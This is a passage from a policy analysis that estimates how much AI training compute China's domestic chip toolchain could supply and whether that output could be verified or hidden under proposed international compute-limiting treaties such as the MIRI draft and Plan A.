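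The low case for foreign tools is the only one in which a target is never reached. After a servicing ban, output falls until it no longer replaces the chips that fail or are retired. The national stock of chips made after 2026 peaks at about 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2032, so a project with a tenth of that stock never has more than about 230,000.

### How much would one project get?

No project is likely to get all the available chips while other customers are waiting. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August 2026 Horinger had received 11% of all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

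The share could be higher than a tenth. DeepSeek reportedly plans to order Huawei chips for a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Huawei could not fill such an order from existing inventory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives enough data to estimate the order's size. The present buildings at Horinger, mostly filled with 910Cs, hold about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing hardware, and a building planned for the 950DT would hold about 270. If the whole gigawatt went to computing hardware, DeepSeek would need 270,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, or a third to a half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 (own arithmetic).

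At the same efficiency, a Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would need 3 to 5 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 for the original. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power is more likely to raise the cost than to prevent construction.

### From a cluster to a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the cluster's peak speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, with each counted at the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS:

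100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

This assumes that the Chinese chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at FP8. Training partly in FP8 could increase the total.

| Cluster, H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days at 35% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
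| 1.475 million | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Matching it in 90 days at 35% utilisation would take about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest cluster in the table could perform slightly more operations than GPT-4's training took (2.1 × 10²⁵), and more than twice the 1.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

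Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers have probably done larger training runs since without publishing the details. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs in late 2026 would use roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than Colossus 2 could do in 90 days (own arithmetic).

A developer with few chips can also train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A cluster of 100,000 chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about 167 days, but it couldn't be used for anything else during that time. Developers rarely give an entire data centre to one run, because they normally need much of their compute for experiments and for serving users.

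### Training on Ascend chips

The 35% in the example may be too high for Chinese hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s, but only 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s or B300s, which Cottier and Bye count as 2.5 H100-equivalents each. With five times as many chips, the Chinese cluster would have to divide the work more finely, and its chips would spend more time exchanging results.

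The Ascend cluster also breaks down more often than the Nvidia cluster. Chips in a large training run work in step, so one failure can stop them all until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model. At a 5% annual failure rate, the Ascend cluster's 200,000 chips would have 27 failures a day, and the Nvidia cluster's 40,000 would have between five and six. If each failure stopped training for ten minutes, the Ascend cluster would lose 19% of its time and the Nvidia cluster 4% (own arithmetic, with an assumed recovery time). Software that keeps spare chips ready could cut both losses.

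Networking is harder to judge. Distant chips in Huawei's largest systems may exchange data slowly because the network has layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods joined by another set of switches. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's connections also slow down outside a rack, from 900 gigabytes per second per chip to 100. Huawei's design could therefore perform well if software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check this.

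The record of training on Ascends is mixed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after the failed R2 run, and Patel and colleagues say the attempt delayed the model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, but predicts that developers will train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western chips. The food-delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

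In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) give the most favourable assessment of Huawei's ecosystem. They call it "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They tested a 950PR and examined DeepSeek's Ascend versions of its software tools, released in September 2026. This evidence is newer than the R2 failure and makes a permanent software handicap look unlikely. But good results on one chip do not establish how well 200,000 would train a model together.

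Shan and Patel also report that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sells the rest in slower versions of the 950, so the average chip may fall short of the 0.5 H100-equivalents assumed here.

No one has published a measured utilisation for a large Ascend training run. At 20%, a plausible low figure, the 100,000 cluster would produce 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The project would need 75% more chips to make up for the lower utilisation. If it got all the output on the middle path for domestic tools, where output rises quickly, getting those extra chips would add less than a year to the wait for most targets.

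### A frontier that moves and one that stands still

All the dates in the table are for a target fixed at its November 2026 level. But the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger, a slower builder, had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, about 6% of the record at the end of that month. It has since grown more than fourfold, but the record has grown faster, so Horinger's share has slipped to 5.5%. If Horinger and Hyperion develop as Epoch AI projects, Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than 4% of Hyperion's total (own arithmetic).

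Chips made with domestic tools would start much further behind. The largest cluster can't keep doubling every seven months until 2035, since it would then be more than ten thousand times its present size. But even if it grew by only 20% a year from now on, a project that received all the output on the middle path would reach at most about four-fifths of its size, around 2042. The project would then fall further behind, because the number of Chinese scanners grows by a smaller percentage each year (own arithmetic).

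If an agreement froze the largest clusters at today's size of 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the same project would catch up in 2035. A project with a steady supply of less than 280,000 H100-equivalents a year would never reach that size, however, because with the failure rate and service life assumed here, its chips would wear out before it accumulated enough of them.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which helps a slow producer match older models. If the compute needed halved every year, matching Grok 4 in 2032 would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a 64th of the original amount. A cluster of about 2,900 H100-equivalents could do that in 90 days at 35% utilisation (own arithmetic, with an assumed rate of progress). The middle path's first year of domestic production would be enough for more than 40 such clusters.

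The gap to an advancing frontier would not shrink, because developers with larger clusters could use the same methods. Capabilities would also keep improving under a hardware freeze. At the same assumed rate, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could do as much in 2035 as one about 500 times larger could do in 2026.

China would benefit only from methods its developers know. Some are published, but finding new ones takes compute as well as people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies spend heavily on experiments to learn which training recipes work before starting a large run. It suggests that Grok 4 may have had scale without the best recipe, because xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

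## Would that volume matter under a treaty that caps or monitors compute?

That volume would matter if the treaty's limits were low. A new Chinese scanner that spent all its time on AI chips and their memory could support about 24,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 0.1% of Nvidia's expected shipments in 2026. The strictest detailed proposal would require monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, and the scanner could support production of that many in about six hours (own arithmetic). Under proposals that allow training runs a thousand times larger, one scanner would make little difference.

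### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve runs above 10²². Each country would also have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and open it to inspection.

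These limits are well below current practice. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict which capabilities a training run of a given size will produce, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit a cluster's speed in operations per second. The table converts those speeds to H100-equivalents at the H100's 16-bit speed (own arithmetic).

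| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Clusters banned above | Clusters monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² | Not set | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |

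The MIRI draft would cover any cluster that exceeds its limit on either speed or memory, and Huawei's chips would reach the memory limit first. That limit is the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. It would take 32 Ascend 950DTs to exceed the limit on speed, but only 14 of the 96 GB version to exceed the limit on memory (own arithmetic). One wafer from SMIC's existing lines supplies enough logic for about 20 of these chips.

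The earlier calculation of training compute, run in reverse, shows how long a cluster needs to reach each limit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. For 10,000 H100-equivalents and the 10²⁴ limit, that gives:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 101,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 days

The next table compares this with the slower assumptions used earlier for Chinese clusters, 16-bit training at 35% utilisation (own arithmetic).

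| Cluster, H100-equivalents | Training assumptions | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8-bit, 50% | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 16-bit, 35% | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9.2 years |
| 100,000 | 8-bit, 50% | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 16-bit, 35% | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |

At the 10²⁴ limit, a tiny share of China's output would be enough to commit a violation within days, so whether any chips escape monitoring matters more than how many China makes. At 10²⁷, volume matters a great deal, because finishing such a run in 90 days on the slower assumptions would take about 370,000 H100-equivalents. On the middle path, lines with only Chinese-assembled tools would not reach that cumulative total until sometime in 2033 (own arithmetic).

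### How small a cluster could go unnoticed?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, but they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The 10,000 figure is based on a single study of satellite images. Its software found every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues similarly expect clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

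Clusters of Chinese chips should be easier to find than these figures imply, because they use more power for the same compute. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, that much power would support only 2,700 to 4,800 H100-equivalents of Ascends (own arithmetic). If sites are detected by their power use, the limit for Ascends would be a quarter to a half of the published one. More efficient Chinese chips would make clusters harder to find.

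Even a cluster of 2,700 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ operations in four to 12 days (own arithmetic). Searching for data centres therefore cannot enforce the MIRI limit by itself, and a treaty would also have to keep new chips out of undeclared clusters. Searching is better suited to enforcing the higher limits. Miotti's ban on clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents starts at roughly the size where searches can reliably find unconcealed clusters, and Aguirre's limit starts at the largest size that concealment might hide.

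China already has many chips that foreign governments can't account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. China could declare these chips when it joined a treaty, but other countries would lack complete sales records to check the declaration against.

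The median is more than domestic tools would produce by the end of 2033 on the middle path, so at the start of a treaty, existing chips are a bigger problem than all-domestic production. But if chips last six years, those smuggled by 2025 will be out of use by the end of 2031. A hidden cluster could run longer only with newer chips, so controlling production becomes more important over time.

### Is it enough to monitor a few suppliers?

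Treaty advocates think production would be comparatively easy to control because so few companies can make advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with nuclear equipment and materials that also have civilian uses. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

Article VI of the MIRI draft relies on this concentration. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML makes all the EUV scanners, and two or three companies dominate HBM. They suggest starting with inspections of HBM production, logic fabs and packaging, and tracking key inputs such as EUV scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same argument and identify the three HBM makers as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They add that fabs capable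 of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain but still consider monitoring feasible. The table shows what the foreign suppliers could report about that supply chain.

| Foreign supplier | Chinese counterpart | What the foreign supplier could report |
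|---|---|---|
| ASML, scanners | Aishengna | The buyers of about 350 immersion scanners, but nothing about Chinese-built ones |
| TSMC, logic and packaging | SMIC, Huawei's fabs and Chinese packaging companies | Past sales of dies, but nothing about new Chinese ones |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, HBM | CXMT and XMC | Past sales of HBM, but nothing about Chinese HBM |

This gap already exists. Huawei is expected to make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 without foreign memory, probably using logic dies from SMIC. TSMC and the three HBM makers would have no record of them. Tracking EUV scanners wouldn't reveal them either, because Chinese fabs have no such scanners. Only ASML and the other foreign toolmakers have relevant records, which cover machines rather than chips.

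Inspectors could also miss AI chips that lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM, but the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected units in 2026, probably has none. Inspectors would have to rely on the chip's arithmetic circuits instead.

China's supply chain is also concentrated, with one or two candidate suppliers for each main part of a scanner. A treaty could therefore cover it by adding perhaps a few dozen companies to the list. The harder problem is that these companies are all under one government. A Dutch or American toolmaker can give its sales records to investigators without Beijing's consent, as five foreign toolmakers did for the House Select Committee. Investigators could get Aishengna's records only if China cooperated. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover how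 the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

The claim about covert fabs is sound for now, since no line with only Chinese tools can make 7nm chips. But a fab would not need to make frontier chips to break a strict treaty. The two-scanner trial line described earlier would make at most 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is commercially negligible. At that rate, though, it could supply a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in about ten weeks.

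Such a line would still be a large project. Tools for its 1,900 wafers a month would cost about $440 million at the 7nm equipment cost that 周 and 李 give (own arithmetic), and probably more because small lines are less efficient. The line would also need rare specialists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the number of people able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication in the hundreds to thousands, and proposes checking that they are not working on covert projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert fab to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

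They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would address much of the weakness in the supplier argument. Immersion scanners are the obvious machines to track in China, because there are hundreds of them rather than millions. The MIRI draft goes further and would require every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China, to approve any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. Taken literally, this would prevent Aishengna from delivering a scanner to SMIC without American consent. China would have to accept an American veto over the growth of its chip industry, which may be the hardest part of the draft to negotiate.

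### Declared fabs under monitoring

If China declares its fabs and admits inspectors, it matters little who built the machines, because inspectors can count chips the same way whether a line uses ASML or Chinese scanners. The important figure is then total chip output, and for years almost all of it will come from foreign tools.

Inspectors would have to count working dies and finished packages. Wafer counts would not be accurate enough, because nobody outside SMIC knows its yields. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950s, an error of five percentage points in the estimated yield, such as 35% instead of 40%, would change the estimate of annual output by about 340,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The MIRI draft provides for these counts by tracking production from the logic and memory fabs through testing and packaging until the chips are installed in a declared cluster. Fabs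 where this was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft also allows the council to cap annual production, so that no country builds enough capacity to break out of the treaty quickly. A cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. With the failure rate and service life assumed earlier, replacing chips in that stock as they fail or age out would take about 380,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly a third of China's expected output in 2026 (own arithmetic). A strict cap would therefore force existing lines to cut production, and China could fill its quota without any new scanners.

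### Undeclared production

In an undeclared fab, the origin of the tools matters because it determines what records outsiders have.

Chips made with foreign tools are the main concern today. At SMIC's present yields, one of ASML's mature scanners could support about 118,000 H100-equivalents a year, including their memory, which is about five times as many as a new Chinese scanner could support. If monitors lost track of 1% of China's 350 ASML scanners, about 400,000 H100-equivalents a year could go unmonitored (own arithmetic, assuming ten exposures per memory wafer and enough of every other tool). ASML's sales records and service visits make such a loss less likely, so a ban on servicing would make a later treaty harder to verify.

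Domestic-tool output becomes the greater concern when Chinese scanners can print 7nm chips, which happens in 2032 on the middle path. No foreign company would know where those scanners were. If the scanners needed a Japanese or German part, its suppliers could still provide a partial check, because sales of the part would set a rough upper limit on the number of scanners.

Even that check disappears with fully domestic output, which is the smallest category but the hardest for outsiders to estimate.

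On the middle path, China would have 32 scanners fit for 7nm at the end of 2032. If three of them were in an undeclared fab, they could support about 72,000 H100-equivalents a year. Once chips began to come off the line, the fab could supply a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in about seven weeks and one of 100,000 in about 17 months. It would need more than five years to make the 370,000 required for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations, and some of the first chips would have failed by then (own arithmetic). Three missing scanners would be a serious breach of the MIRI draft but a much smaller threat to a treaty with Aguirre's limits.

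### Withdrawal and open expansion

A country that leaves a treaty does not need to hide its fabs. Other countries would want to know how quickly it could expand and whether they could stop it.

The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during that time. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

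Existing chips would matter most in the first months, followed by chips made with foreign tools. If ASML stopped supporting its scanners, SMIC could still process 360,000 to 1.1 million wafers during the gradual decline described earlier. If China used all of those wafers for AI, they could provide logic for 3.6 million to 11 million H100-equivalents, although China would probably run short of memory first (own arithmetic).

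Over a longer period, output from domestic tools would matter more. Once imported parts ran out, only fully domestic output could keep growing, and trade sanctions could not stop that growth. The remaining options in the MIRI draft are "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues also consider a stricter treaty that would decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. That estimate would apply to China only if the treaty also covered its scanner makers and their suppliers. If China kept its domestic tools working, the main delay would be the months it takes to process the first wafers and package the chips.

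### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike the MIRI draft, the plan allows a large, supervised expansion of computing power and is meant to slow progress in algorithms.

Plan A would track 98.5% of chips with the help of audited facilities called whitesites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). According to the same summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes it would be ten years before anyone could build untrackable computing power.

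The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the plan competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

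On the middle path, lines with only Chinese-assembled tools would take until early 2035 to make 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Diverting chips before a deal would be much faster, so Plan A's central estimate of covert compute does not depend on an all-domestic toolchain. The ten-year window does depend on one, because a window opening in 2026 would close in 2036, four years after domestic-tool production starts on the middle path and a year after fully domestic production starts. The window therefore looks too long unless the deal also tracks Chinese scanners.

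The AI Futures Project and the MIRI researchers disagree about how much a small covert project matters. In Plan A, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has only 0.25% of the world's compute, so legal developers should stay far ahead of it. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about half an hour (own arithmetic). China's domestic-tool output in 2033, 0.4 million H100-equivalents in the middle case, would be a minor problem under Plan A but a major one under the MIRI draft.

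### Objections to Plan A

The most common objection in the discussion of *AI 2040* is that limits on hardware could fail if researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI. One commenter expected such a method to emerge and spread while researchers could still publish freely, and said the plan did nothing to prevent this. Someone replied that this criticism was overstated, since the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project was open to stricter limits on sharing research if there were enough political support, but worried that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

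In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another reader asked whether the model of covert projects allowed for a sudden advance, such as a brain-like design. The reply was that large advances that need far less compute than leading models use have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A obviously makes them more likely.

Algorithmic progress could also make small clusters dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, faster than the halving assumed earlier. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2032 could match one of 7.3 million in 2026 (own arithmetic). This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

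Critics have also asked whether a covert project could avoid AI chips altogether. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The essay argues that not even the Chinese government could do this secretly. A treaty with a high training limit can therefore focus on AI chips. The estimate is less reassuring if the limit is 10²⁴, because training at that level takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

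Another objection is that Plan A's expansion of computing power would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, since countries could quickly use the extra chips to develop more capable AI. One contributor to *AI 2040* preferred a version that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A reply described this as one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

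Restricting the supply of chips would make China's domestic toolchain more important. In Plan A, 400,000 H100-equivalents a year would be very few next to hundreds of millions of others. If the treaty instead held the world's stock at 20 million, the same output would add 2% a year, and an undeclared fab could steadily increase its country's share while other countries' stocks stayed the same (own arithmetic, with an assumed stock).
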